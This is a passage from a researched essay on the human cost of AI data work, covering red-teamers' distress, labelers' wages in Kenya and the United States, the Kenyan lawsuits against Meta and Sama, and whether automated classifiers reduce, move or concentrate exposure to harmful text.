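The direct evidence in *When Testing AI Tests Us* comes largely from *AURA* (2024), a study of people who do content work for AI safety, and from a newspaper essay by two red-teamers. Reported symptoms include guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. Workers in *AURA* felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job. Unlike skilled moderators, who remove more abuse, successful red-teamers produce some, even though their purpose is to stop other people from doing so.

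Other red-teamers, who worked on an early Anthropic project, felt positive about their tasks. An annotator who had provoked the chatbot in the 2022 study said, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said", and added that the words didn't reflect real beliefs. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* concluded in 2024 that there was little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

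Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, assessed 20 people before and after asking them to draw stereotypes about their own group out of a language model. The participants had studied at universities outside Seoul, a group that South Koreans often stereotype as less able. Over sessions of two to two and a half hours, they experienced stress and came to think more negatively about their group, but they also felt more capable and took pride in protecting others like them.

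The study had no comparison group, and a single session can't show the effects of months of the work. The researchers also turned away seven applicants whose answers on a trauma questionnaire suggested that the task might harm them, so the results cover only people who passed this screening. A company that hires red-teamers without such screening could see worse effects.

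## Pay and outsourcing in data work

People who label data for AI earn from about $1 to more than $85 an hour. The Kenyan workers described so far are near the bottom of that range and work for outsourcing firms rather than the companies that use their labels. Besides pay, outsourcing affects who covers a worker's medical treatment and whom an injured worker can sue.

### Pay and the living wage in Kenya

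A living wage is enough for workers and their families to afford a basic but decent standard of living. Researchers calculate it from local prices, often using Richard and Martha Anker's method. The Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Rural Kericho, Kenya* (2025) applies this method to a tea-growing area in western Kenya, where a family of five needs 51,646 shillings a month. The calculation assumes 1.74 earners per family, so each has to take home about 29,700 shillings. Adding payroll taxes and similar deductions brings the living wage to 34,604 shillings ($268) a month.

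Sama, the outsourcing firm that labeled text for OpenAI, raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238) in August 2025, according to Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based research project that scores companies on working conditions. That is 71 percent above the national minimum wage of 18,047 shillings that took effect in May 2026 (WageIndicator, *Minimum Wage Increased in Kenya from 01 May 2026*, 2026), but 11 percent below the living wage in Kericho, a farming area. Sama's Kenyan staff work in Nairobi, where living costs are usually higher, so their shortfall against a living wage is probably larger.

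Sama maintains that its employees receive a living wage (GhanaWeb, 2026), and it told Fairwork that it uses the Anker method to calculate that wage. But Fairwork found that Sama's calculation leaves out food for the worker's dependents, and food is usually the biggest expense in a low-income household.

Sama's minimum pay works out to about $1.22 an hour, based on a 45-hour week, or 195 hours a month. Its minimums in Uganda are slightly higher in dollars, at $247 a month in Gulu and $266 in Kampala.

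Fairwork gave Sama 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023, based partly on interviews with 32 workers. Sama did not let Fairwork into its sites or approve a company-wide survey, so the researchers found workers through unions, worker organizations and social media. Workers recruited this way probably have more complaints than their colleagues, and the researchers didn't aim for a representative sample. Fairwork confirmed that Sama pays on time and above the legal minimum, but one annotator who had recently had a raise still borrowed money to cover his living costs. Workers also described unpaid overtime, because meetings, corrections to earlier tasks and wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours. Sama then changed its overtime policy to count all of these as working time.

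Kenyans who work through online platforms may earn less. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives early results from its survey of 57 data workers, run with the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group. In the month before the survey, women earned an average of 21,850 shillings ($169) from their main platform or employer, and men earned 26,107 ($202). Women also averaged 20 hours of unpaid work that month, and 28 percent of men reported unpaid tasks such as training, administration and dealing with potential clients.

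After WageIndicator adjusted for hours worked, 94 percent of the women and 72 percent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. It also compared their earnings with a "living tariff", which adds costs that self-employed people pay themselves, such as insurance, internet access and electricity. About two in ten men and no women reached it. The sample is small, and people filled in the survey during a wave of layoffs, so these percentages are rough.

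Workers report even lower rates. Ephantus Kanyugi, the association's vice president, told WageIndicator about a platform that offered $0.30 for 1,000 tasks. At three seconds a task, that is $0.36 an hour. He also described a worker with three jobs who earned less than $300 a month.

Michael Geoffrey Asia, the association's secretary general, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Asia then started a second job, writing sexual messages to lonely people on behalf of chatbots. He said that he developed insomnia and PTSD and lost interest in sex. His case suggests that low pay can add to psychological harm, because workers who can't live on one job take another, where the first employer's limits on exposure don't apply.

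### Pay in the United States

The Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 for the Communications Workers of America report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. That is below the US government's 2025 poverty guideline of $26,650 for a family of three. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

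Paid hours leave out the time workers spend waiting for tasks. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for this time. A worker with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting averages $11.76 an hour. The report also lists unpaid training among the reasons workers struggle to make ends meet.

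A union has an interest in showing bad conditions, and workers with grievances are more likely to answer its survey, so the results are better evidence that such jobs exist in the United States than that $15 is the typical wage.

### The market for experts

Developers also hire doctors, lawyers, scientists and other professionals to write and grade difficult examples. Mercor, an American company that recruits them, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. Investors valued the company at $2 billion in February 2025 and $10 billion by October.

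Expert data work is well paid but rarely full time. Mercor said it had more than 30,000 experts and paid out about $1.5 million a day. At $85 an hour, that covers about 17,600 hours of work, or an average of 35 minutes a day for each expert.

Some labels for pretraining filters come from highly qualified people, such as the experts who helped O'Brien and colleagues build their biology filter. Recognizing dangerous virology takes years of study, but almost any adult can recognize cruelty, so developers can choose from a far larger pool of workers to label it.

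Wages in data work seem to depend more on how scarce a skill is than on how unpleasant the material is. The Kenyans who labeled abusive text for OpenAI got a $70 monthly bonus for explicit content, but over a 195-hour month that added only 36 cents an hour.

| Workers | Reported pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers of abusive text, Kenya, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax | Perrigo |
| Sama's lowest-paid staff, Kenya, 2025 | $238 a month, about $1.22 an hour | Fairwork |
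| Sama's lowest-paid staff, Uganda, 2025 | $247 to $266 a month, about $1.27 to $1.37 an hour | Fairwork |
| Kenyan data workers, main job only, 2026 | Average of $169 a month for women and $202 for men | WageIndicator |
| US data workers | Median of $15 an hour | Communications Workers of America |
| Mercor's experts, 2025 | Average of more than $85 an hour | Mercor |

The American median pay is about 12 times Sama's minimum pay in Kenya. The difference in living standards is smaller, because rent and food cost much less in Nairobi than in most American cities.

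### From the developer to the worker

There may be other contractors between the developer and the outsourcing firm that employs the workers, and some workers never learn who the client is.

Only part of what a developer pays an outsourcing company reaches the worker. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the labelers Perrigo interviewed took home between 11 and 16 percent of that. Based on Sama's own pay range, the share was 12 to 30 percent. The rest also had to cover overheads, so a developer can't raise wages just by paying more unless the contract specifies what the worker receives. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, told WageIndicator that people who work directly for Meta tend to earn good money, but that wages are extremely low once the work is outsourced.

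Data workers have little job security because clients are free to leave. Sama ties the length of its contracts to the length of its projects, and Fairwork found that even people who had worked there for years had no permanent contracts. Between contracts, workers are "benched", waiting without wages or benefits for a possible renewal. Workers told Fairwork that the fear of losing their contracts made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. That fear gives annotators a strong reason not to tell a manager that the material is making them ill.

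Secrecy rules also limit what data workers can say about their jobs. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes an exit form that barred former Sama staff from discussing the company or their work for five years. In March 2026, a Sama manager told employees not to comment to journalists about Sama or its clients. Companies have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, because annotators may see private images of people who never agreed to it, but that doesn't explain why workers shouldn't talk about their pay, their hours or what the job did to them.

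Health care usually depends on the job as well. Former Facebook moderators say in their court case that they had medical cover of about 50,000 shillings ($387), or in some cases 75,000 ($580). Fairwork found that Sama gives private health insurance to workers on fixed-term contracts but not to casual workers. Among the American data workers, 23 percent had insurance through their employer. Insurance that ends with the contract doesn't cover illness that continues afterward, as many of the Kenyan moderators' illnesses did.

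Responsibility is also easy to dispute when two companies share control of a job. Moderators in Kenya told AFP that they had 55 to 65 seconds for each video and risked being fired if they were too slow. Meta replied that reviewers have no quotas and that nobody pressures them to decide quickly. Both statements could be true if the outsourcing firm set the targets to meet its own commitments. OpenAI gave a similar answer about its contract with Sama.

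Fairwork reported in 2025 that Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labor and human rights violations. If the client isn't the employer and the outsourcing firm has limited liability, an injured worker may have nobody to sue.

### What 1,500 hours of labeling would cost

Wages for the 1,500-hour labeling job would be $3,000 at $2 an hour, roughly the most the Kenyan labelers took home, and $45,000 at $30 an hour, twice the American median.

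Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 AI processors to train a model of 6.9 billion parameters. They reported a cost of about $35,000 per model, or $1.75 per processor-hour, which is about what an hour of a Kenyan labeler's time cost.

| Rate | Cost of 1,500 hours | Compared with one $35,000 training run |
|---|---|---|
| $2 an hour, Kenyan take-home pay | $3,000 | 9% |
| $12.50 an hour, the price OpenAI paid Sama | $18,750 | 54% |
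| $30 an hour | $45,000 | 129% |
| $85 an hour, Mercor's average | $127,500 | 364% |

For an academic group with a small model, labeling at $30 an hour would more than double the cost of a single run. The cost per model falls if the group trains several models on the same filtered corpus, because it pays for the labels once. Spread over five models, the $45,000 labeling cost adds about a quarter to the cost of each.

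Large developers have much less excuse. DeepSeek's corpus of 32 trillion tokens is 58 times as large as the one Tice and colleagues used. Training even a model as small as theirs on it would cost about $2 million at the same cost per token, and $45,000 is around 2 percent of that. DeepSeek's actual model is far bigger, so $45,000 would be an even smaller share of its training cost.

That calculation covers one category in one language. The more demanding version of the job, in 15 languages, takes 180,000 hours, which would cost $360,000 at $2 an hour and $5.4 million at $30. The $5 million difference is large enough to matter to a company, and it helps explain why such work goes to Nairobi.

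A living wage in Kenya would cost far less than $30 an hour, however. Sama's floor is 3,799 shillings a month below the Kericho living wage, or about 15 cents an hour. Closing that gap for the 1,500-hour job would add about $226. If Nairobi's living wage were twice Kericho's, the extra cost would be about $2,300. Savings this small can't determine whether a filter is affordable.

The figures include wages but leave out much of what a careful project would need, such as training, supervision, paid breaks and treatment for anyone who becomes ill. Paying $30 an hour would not make the text less harmful to read. The comparison with computing costs shows that a developer can afford to pay more, but how much more it should pay depends on what counts as a fair deal.

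### The Kenyan cases against Meta and Sama

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. Sama fired him in 2019 after he organized more than 100 colleagues, according to TIME. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. He said he earned about $2.20 an hour and that the job advertisements hadn't warned applicants about what they would see. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*.

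Meta mainly argued that a Kenyan court had no power over it because it is incorporated in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case. Nothias (2026) writes that Motaung's lawyers persuaded the judge partly by pointing out that Meta offers its products and earns advertising revenue in Kenya.

By then Meta had decided to end content moderation at Sama's Nairobi hub, and Sama was dismissing the moderators. More than 180 of them sued in March 2023 (counts range from 183 to 187). They said the dismissals were unlawful and that Meta had told Majorel, the new contractor, not to hire them. Meta again replied that it was outside the court's jurisdiction and had never employed them. In April 2023 the labor court ruled that Meta could be sued.

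On June 2, 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya issued interim orders, which apply while a case awaits trial. He found that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts in Facebook's own software. He ordered Meta to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care, and told Sama to keep paying the moderators and stop the redundancies. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) describes this as probably the first ruling of its kind in the world. Foxglove is backing the moderators, and a trial court can still reverse an interim finding.

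The two sides then tried mediation, which failed in October 2023. The moderators rejected an offer as too low, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023). Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said the companies had been buying time. In December the labor court declined to hold Meta in contempt for not paying the moderators, because it found no deliberate disobedience.

In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop the cases and held that the labor court had jurisdiction over them. AP reported that the moderators wanted $1.6 billion in compensation, although Nothias gives the same figure for a separate lawsuit about Facebook's role in violence in Ethiopia. Meta and Sama took the dispute to the Supreme Court. Eastleigh Voice's *Court allows Facebook moderators' case against Meta to proceed* reports that the labor court refused to suspend its hearings in the meantime.

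The next ruling came in April 2026, two months after the court had postponed it. Ground News' *Kenya* (2026), a short summary on a news aggregator, describes it as a decision in favor of 187 former moderators, but it did not settle the case. According to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026), the court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to appear for cross-examination about her sworn statement, which the moderators say misleadingly denied Meta's involvement in hiring and firing them. The court also summoned witnesses for Sama and from the workplace safety authorities, and it refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition.

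The moderators won the right to question the companies' witnesses, but the court did not find Meta or Sama liable and awarded no compensation. No news outlet appears to have reported an appeal. Nearly four years after Motaung sued, the claims about trafficking, pay and mental health had not gone to a full hearing.

Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims. They say professionals were available at the workplace to look after the moderators' mental health. The moderators allege that they earned about $2.20 an hour while people doing the same job in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. That gap alone wouldn't prove the pay was illegal, since employers commonly pay different wages in different countries. Who employed the moderators matters more for the AI industry, because developers buy labels through the same kind of contract.

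### The 2026 layoffs and a new lawsuit

On April 16, 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi, as reported in Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama had stopped moderating content three years earlier but still labeled data for Meta's AI systems, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Meta ended that contract, citing shortcomings at Sama, which said it had tried to keep the work. The layoffs covered roughly a third of Sama's Kenyan workforce.

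Muthoni reported in August that 30 of the workers who lost their jobs were suing Meta and Sama. They had annotated images, audio and video, including footage from Meta's smart glasses, to train AI. One of them, known in the case as MAE, said that every task on his first day was sexual and that this wasn't part of his job description. He alleged that some of the material showed the sexual abuse of children. He said that when he protested, he was given a non-disclosure agreement to sign.

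MAE also claims that Sama threatened staff over confidentiality after details of the project leaked, and that it made him redundant on April 30 to stop the workers from pursuing their complaints. Sama attributes the layoffs to the loss of the contract. The workers want the court to cancel the secrecy agreements and award them 100 million shillings ($774,000) each. For 30 people, that would total 3 billion shillings, though the reported total is 3.6 billion.

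The court hasn't tested the workers' claims. If they are right, an outsourcing firm can stop moderating social media and still expose its staff to abusive content through AI labeling. Their case is closer to data curation than Motaung's, although they worked with images and video instead of text.

Sama laid off 1,108 people after a client left. Even if they all earned only Sama's minimum salary, together they lost about $264,000 a month. WageIndicator reported that many planned to look for work on other platforms or leave Nairobi because they could no longer support themselves, and that some had turned to drugs or alcohol. Edwin Mwaura, who kept his job, has labeled data for eight years and told WageIndicator that employers outside the industry don't recognize his experience.

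Critics of the outsourcing model want to reform the work rather than end it. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organization, called in November for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms. A developer that cancels a contract because of bad publicity avoids future complaints, but the workers, including those already ill, lose their wages and often their health insurance. The threat of losing the work also helps explain why people accept poor terms. Whether that makes the terms exploitative is a separate moral question.

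Sama issued its redundancy notices under Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which entitles redundant workers to at least 15 days' pay for each full year of service. For someone with two years on the minimum salary, that comes to about $238. Sama pays no severance to workers whose fixed-term contracts expire.

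## Whether automated classifiers remove the human cost or move it

Sama's layoffs followed the loss of a client, but software could also end this kind of work. If classifiers screened all the material, it would harm nobody new. Whether they can depends on who trained them to recognize it and who checks what they miss.

### Four possible outcomes

An automated classifier removes the human cost of reading distressing documents if people stop reading them altogether, and reduces it if people read fewer of them in total. It moves the cost if other people take over the reading, such as annotators abroad who label the classifier's training examples. It concentrates the cost if a smaller group does the reading and each person sees more distressing documents, or worse ones, than before.

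| Outcome | Readers | Distressing documents a day, in total | For each reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the classifier | 100 | 4,000 | 40 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Moved | 100 other people | 4,000 | 40 |
| Concentrated | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |

In the last row, total exposure has also halved, so one change can both reduce exposure and concentrate it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the risk of illness rises with exposure, which the studies of moderators do not establish.

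### Who labeled the data for three filters

Maini and colleagues, who built the SafeLM model, say in the abstract of their paper's first version that GPT-4 labeled the 10,000 examples used to train their classifier. In the methods section, they call these examples "expert-annotated". They later left both the number and the labeler out of the conference version's abstract.

The labels appear to come from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that scored a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 and gave a brief reason for each score. The researchers then held back some of these scores to use as the correct answers in tests. The procedure has no step in which experts label 10,000 pages, so "expert-annotated" is probably a loose description or a mistake.

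People did contribute in smaller ways. For the small classifier, Maini and colleagues combined 30,000 random web pages with 9,000 toxic examples. A third of these were comments from the Jigsaw dataset, which human raters had labeled years earlier. Another third came from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic statements that a language model wrote, and the rest were posts from 4chan.

The researchers also compared candidate models against some human scores, a process they refined on 128 random web pages. If people scored all 128, the work took about six hours. The comparison was useful because it showed that Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and the human reviewers had scored 0. One Llama model gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

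O'Brien and colleagues relied more on experts, but they didn't hire anyone to label a corpus. They took scientific papers from WMDP, a public benchmark that tests knowledge related to weapons. Its developers had already separated biology papers with sensitive content from those on general biology, partly by excluding papers with certain keywords. Those papers and similar presorted documents made up about 37 percent of the classifier's training set.

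A small Llama model produced another 32 percent of the documents by rewriting papers as lectures, exams or news articles, and each rewrite kept the original's label. A larger Llama model labeled the remaining 30 percent, which were web documents the blocklist had flagged. About seven in ten labels therefore come from how the benchmark's developers sorted their documents. The sorting took expertise, but virology papers are not traumatic to read.

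Anthropic's filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons relied even more on models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to detect such text. They had no labeled documents for testing these methods, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. An ordinary version of the model answered harmless science questions, and a version without the usual refusals answered questions from the WMDP benchmark. They labeled each answer harmless or harmful according to which set its question came from.

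They filtered the data with a small model fine-tuned on labeled examples. For details, they refer readers to earlier Anthropic work in which a language model writes the examples from a list of rules. The human reading they report was a review of samples the filter had flagged, which the reviewers found did contain the kind of information they wanted to remove. That check can reveal false alarms but not misses, since nobody reviewed what the filter had let through.

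Chen and colleagues suggest using the same method to remove research papers that explain how an AI could deceive or sabotage. That would curate for dispositions, and the reviewers would read technical papers. A filter for cruelty would be a harder test of whether classifiers remove the human cost, and of these three filters only SafeLM's covers anything similar.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, labeled their fine-tuning data. Volunteers labeled a representative subset, which the developers used to compare several classifiers. The best one, built on a 32-billion-parameter model, then labeled the whole dataset. The amount of human labeling no longer depended on the size of the dataset, so this method clearly reduced the human burden.

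### Where the labeling model learned its judgments

GPT-4o-mini can score a racist page for harmfulness because it has already learned what people find harmful. It learned some of this in pretraining, from text such as forum rules, court judgments and arguments about hate speech. People wrote that text for their own reasons, and no developer had to pay anyone to read it.

Models learn more in post-training, when people rate answers to harmful requests and try to provoke bad ones. Filters can also contribute. OpenAI said that Sama's labels had helped it clean its training data, so some of GPT-4o-mini's judgments may derive from the work of the labelers in Nairobi. No public document appears to trace that connection, and OpenAI has had many other sources of labels since 2022.

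RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta first used Google's Gemini to review posts, then switched to its own model, trained on the decisions of human moderators. Moderators who removed a video were also producing a training example for the system that would take over part of their job. Meta has meanwhile been employing fewer moderators.

In these cases the cost has partly moved to people who did the work earlier. Whether it still counts as a cost of today's filters depends on why one is asking. Raters read the Jigsaw comments once, and developers have since used the labeled comments to clean the Dolma corpus and to train SafeLM's classifier. Minder and colleagues then ran that classifier over a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens for a model of their own. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) studied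 when in training the SafeLM team's interventions work best. None of this required anyone to reread the comments, so refusing to use the old labels would not reduce anyone's exposure.

A labeler who became ill from the work is harmed for as long as the illness lasts. This matters for compensation, but it is a weak reason not to build another filter with the same labels.

Labels may also need replacing as slang changes and developers revise their definitions. Suppose a developer replaces a fifth of the labels from the 1,500-hour job each year, which is a guess, and checks the filter twice a year by reading 3,000 random documents. The replacements would take 300 hours and the two audits another 300, for a total of 600 hours a year, or less than a third of one full-time job. Most of the audited documents would be harmless, but the new labels would probably involve more distressing text.

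### The case that the cost is nearly gone

A developer filtering a corpus today can have a model do nearly all the labeling. O'Brien and colleagues used the larger Llama model to label about 75,000 web documents. At three minutes per document, one person would have needed 3,750 hours to read them. Where no labeled examples exist, a model can write them, as Claude did for Anthropic's filter. A developer who adds examples of good behavior instead of removing bad text doesn't need to search the corpus at all.

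Running a filter is also cheap. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filter took about a day and a half on 80 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, which would cost about $5,000 at the $1.75 an hour that Tice and colleagues paid for the same kind of processor. The blocklist flagged about 43 million documents across both batches of training data. Reading them at three minutes each would take people roughly 2.1 million hours and cost $4.3 million even at $2 an hour. Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to run over a whole corpus in 2025 and used a much smaller model. As prices fall, developers can afford better models for the same job.

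A developer filtering a corpus can also tolerate mistakes that a platform can't, because nobody complains about a missing web page. O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so it removed a document if any part scored above about 1 percent. This cut 4.96 percent of the later batch of training data, compared with 2.02 percent at a threshold of 0.5. Discarding the doubtful documents was easier than paying people to check them, and the model's general abilities didn't noticeably suffer.

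A model also doesn't have to label harmful text perfectly to replace a person. In the studies of agreement between human readers, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.46 for two students judging web sentences to 0.77 for two experts. If a model agreed with each reader about as well as the readers agreed with each other, replacing one of them with the model would not make the labels noticeably worse.

The argument needs stronger evidence that models have reached this level on harmful text. In Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. But Claude had written the test documents itself. The SafeLM researchers tested their classifiers against scores from GPT-4o-mini, so a high result means agreement with another model. They also compared models with people on ordinary web text, but described the result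 without giving a rate of agreement.

Meta's figures are more recent and come from real posts. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's March 2026 announcement, Meta's system found twice as much content involving adult sexual solicitation as human review teams did in early tests, and cut errors by more than 60 percent. Meta has an interest in making its product look good, and the summary doesn't explain how the company identified errors. If it used its senior reviewers' decisions as the standard, people still had to review the content to supply the correct answers.

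Minder and colleagues' audit of SafeLM's classifier shows how much a filter can differ from the judgments it was supposed to copy. Of the 975 documents that the classifier placed in the most severe category, a stronger model confirmed only 2.7 percent, or about 26, as severe. The stronger model also gave lower scores to 85 percent of the documents that the classifier had scored 3 and 98 percent of those it had scored 4. The audit suggests that the classifier's labels alone are a poor guide to how much harmful text a corpus contains, though it didn't measure agreement with people either.

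On balance, the case that automated classifiers reduce human work is strong for labeling. A developer who wants to remove a familiar category of English text, such as hate speech or pornography, probably needs tens of hours of human reading, where a team once needed thousands. The case is weaker for checking, where a model's mistakes are hardest to see.

### What still needs people

Using one model to audit another works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 harmful documents and the filter misses 100 of them. If the auditing model was trained on similar data, it might recognize only 20 of those 100. The estimated miss rate would then be about 2 percent instead of the true 10 percent. A person who reads a random sample of what the filter let through may also make mistakes, but they are less likely to be the same ones the filter made.

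Anthropic's experiments show the same danger with synthetic tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the test documents, so Chen and colleagues added it as a second step after the small fine-tuned model. But a language model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, the opposite of what they wanted. They suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones. They found this out only after a full training run. A few hundred real documents with reliable labels might have revealed it sooner.

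New categories also require more human work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering that removes sexual content and personal information from a pretraining corpus, and its developers plan to add detection tailored to individual harms. Someone has to decide what counts as each harm. A model can write the first examples, but they will reflect the kinds of harm it already recognizes. If a new form of abuse spreads under a code word, the first people to notice it will probably be those who have seen the material.

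Filtering pretraining data takes more human labor in languages with little text online than in English. O'Brien and colleagues filtered DCLM, an English web corpus. Particle News reports Meta's claim that its new systems work in languages used by 98 percent of people online. If about 6 billion people are online, the other 2 percent is 120 million people, and the systems may not work equally well in all the languages they cover. When the available models handle a language badly, a developer has to find speakers to read the worst text in it, and there may be few of them.

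Active learning can send people the cases that a classifier is least sure about. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, trained three small models on a tenth of a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts and ran them on the rest. People labeled only the prompts whose average harm score fell between 0.35 and 0.65. This saved a lot of work because annotators never saw the clear cases.

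The saving also changes what people read. If the scores are accurate, about half of the documents in that middle band are harmful. In a corpus where only 0.29 percent of documents are hateful, as Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, a person reading from the band would meet hateful text about 170 times as often as someone reading at random. But the most blatant abuse should score close to 1 and stay out of the band. The remaining text is ambiguous, such as a survivor's account that resembles a boast, or a story that may or may not glorify violence. Judging it takes concentration, so readers may find it more tiring even if it is less graphic.

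Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Adding human readers probably wouldn't solve this, because they may also see nothing wrong when they judge documents one at a time. Testing the trained model is a better check on its dispositions, but some of that testing is red-teaming, so part of the human burden would move from people who read harmful text to people who try to make the model produce it.

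### What happened when platforms automated moderation

Social media companies have automated far more review work than AI developers have given to people, so their experience can help show how automation affects the remaining human reviewers. TikTok and Meta have both cut human review since 2025.

Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and that automated detection accounted for more than 97 percent of the removals. TikTok therefore removed at most about 5.6 million videos in some other way, or around 62,000 a day. Moderators saw more than this, because the figure doesn't count videos they watched and left online.

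TikTok has repeatedly cut its moderation staff. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) describes a further round that affected Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. TikTok didn't answer questions about how many jobs were lost in Singapore. In the United States it is cutting 250 jobs and planned to close its Nashville office in October, according to Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026). TikTok described the American cuts as a reorganization to improve efficiency.

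Some of the work has moved instead of disappearing. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports hundreds of layoffs in Ireland and Spain as the platforms adopt AI and move some of the moderation elsewhere. People in another country may be watching the same videos, possibly for less money, so the layoffs alone can't show how much human review AI has replaced or whether the human cost has fallen.

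Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to find and remove serious violations over the next few years. It also planned to rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators.

By June, language models had taken over about half of the Meta review requests that used to go to people. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year. Some headlines overstated Meta's plan to go further. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applies the 90 percent figure to staff, but The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) describes it as a share of the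 review workload for specific formats. A 90 percent cut in human review of one format could leave most moderators in place if they mainly review other formats.

People still handle the cases where mistakes are most serious. At Meta these include appeals from users whose accounts the company has disabled and reports to law enforcement. Reports to law enforcement are likely to concern child abuse, terrorism or a threat to someone's life, so this part of the job is probably among the most distressing. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators deal with what the algorithms miss, including pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse.

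Her account doesn't show whether each moderator now sees more of this material than before. That depends on which posts the software handles. Suppose 100 moderators each review 400 posts a day, and a tenth of the posts are disturbing. The software then handles half of the 40,000 posts, and the company keeps 50 moderators, who each still review 400.

| What the software takes | Disturbing posts left for people | Disturbing posts for each moderator |
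|---|---|---|
| An even mix of posts | 2,000 | 40, the same as before |
| Mostly harmless posts, with 1,000 disturbing ones | 3,000 | 60 |
| Most of the obvious abuse, 3,000 disturbing posts | 1,000 | 20 |

Total exposure falls in all three cases, but the cost is concentrated only in the second. Classifiers do best on obvious abuse, which suggests an outcome like the third. But spam and scams are also easy to automate, and Meta emphasizes scams in its early results, which would push the outcome toward the second. Neither TikTok nor Meta appears to have published figures on how much disturbing material each moderator saw before and after the change. Without such figures, a company could truthfully report that it has halved human review even if the remaining moderators are worse off.

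Automation should reduce the need for human review further in pretraining than it has in content moderation, because two of the reasons platforms still need people don't apply. The writer of a web page rarely learns that a developer deleted it from a corpus, so there are no appeals, and reviewers don't have to judge threats to someone's life within minutes. A developer can also discard every doubtful document, whereas a platform that removed every doubtful post would drive users away.

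Automated classifiers may still leave a few people reading severe material. A team that builds a cruelty filter with model labels might employ two or three people to write the definition, settle disputed cases and read what the filter missed. They would handle far fewer documents than a moderation team, but a large share would describe torture or abuse.

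## Measures that protect reviewers and how well they work

An employer can protect the people who still read severe material by changing what they see, limiting how much they see, choosing who does the job, or offering support and treatment. Steiger and colleagues, two of whom worked for the outsourcing firm TaskUs, recommended all four kinds of measures in a 2021 review. They had little direct evidence from moderators, so they drew on research about police officers, journalists and emergency dispatchers. Researchers have since tested several of the measures, with mostly disappointing results.

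### Blurring, greyscale and muted sound

Removing color or detail from an image should make it less upsetting, because vivid pictures provoke stronger reactions. Since 2019, Facebook has let its moderators blur images and video or mute the sound. No published experiment appears to have tested muting on its own.

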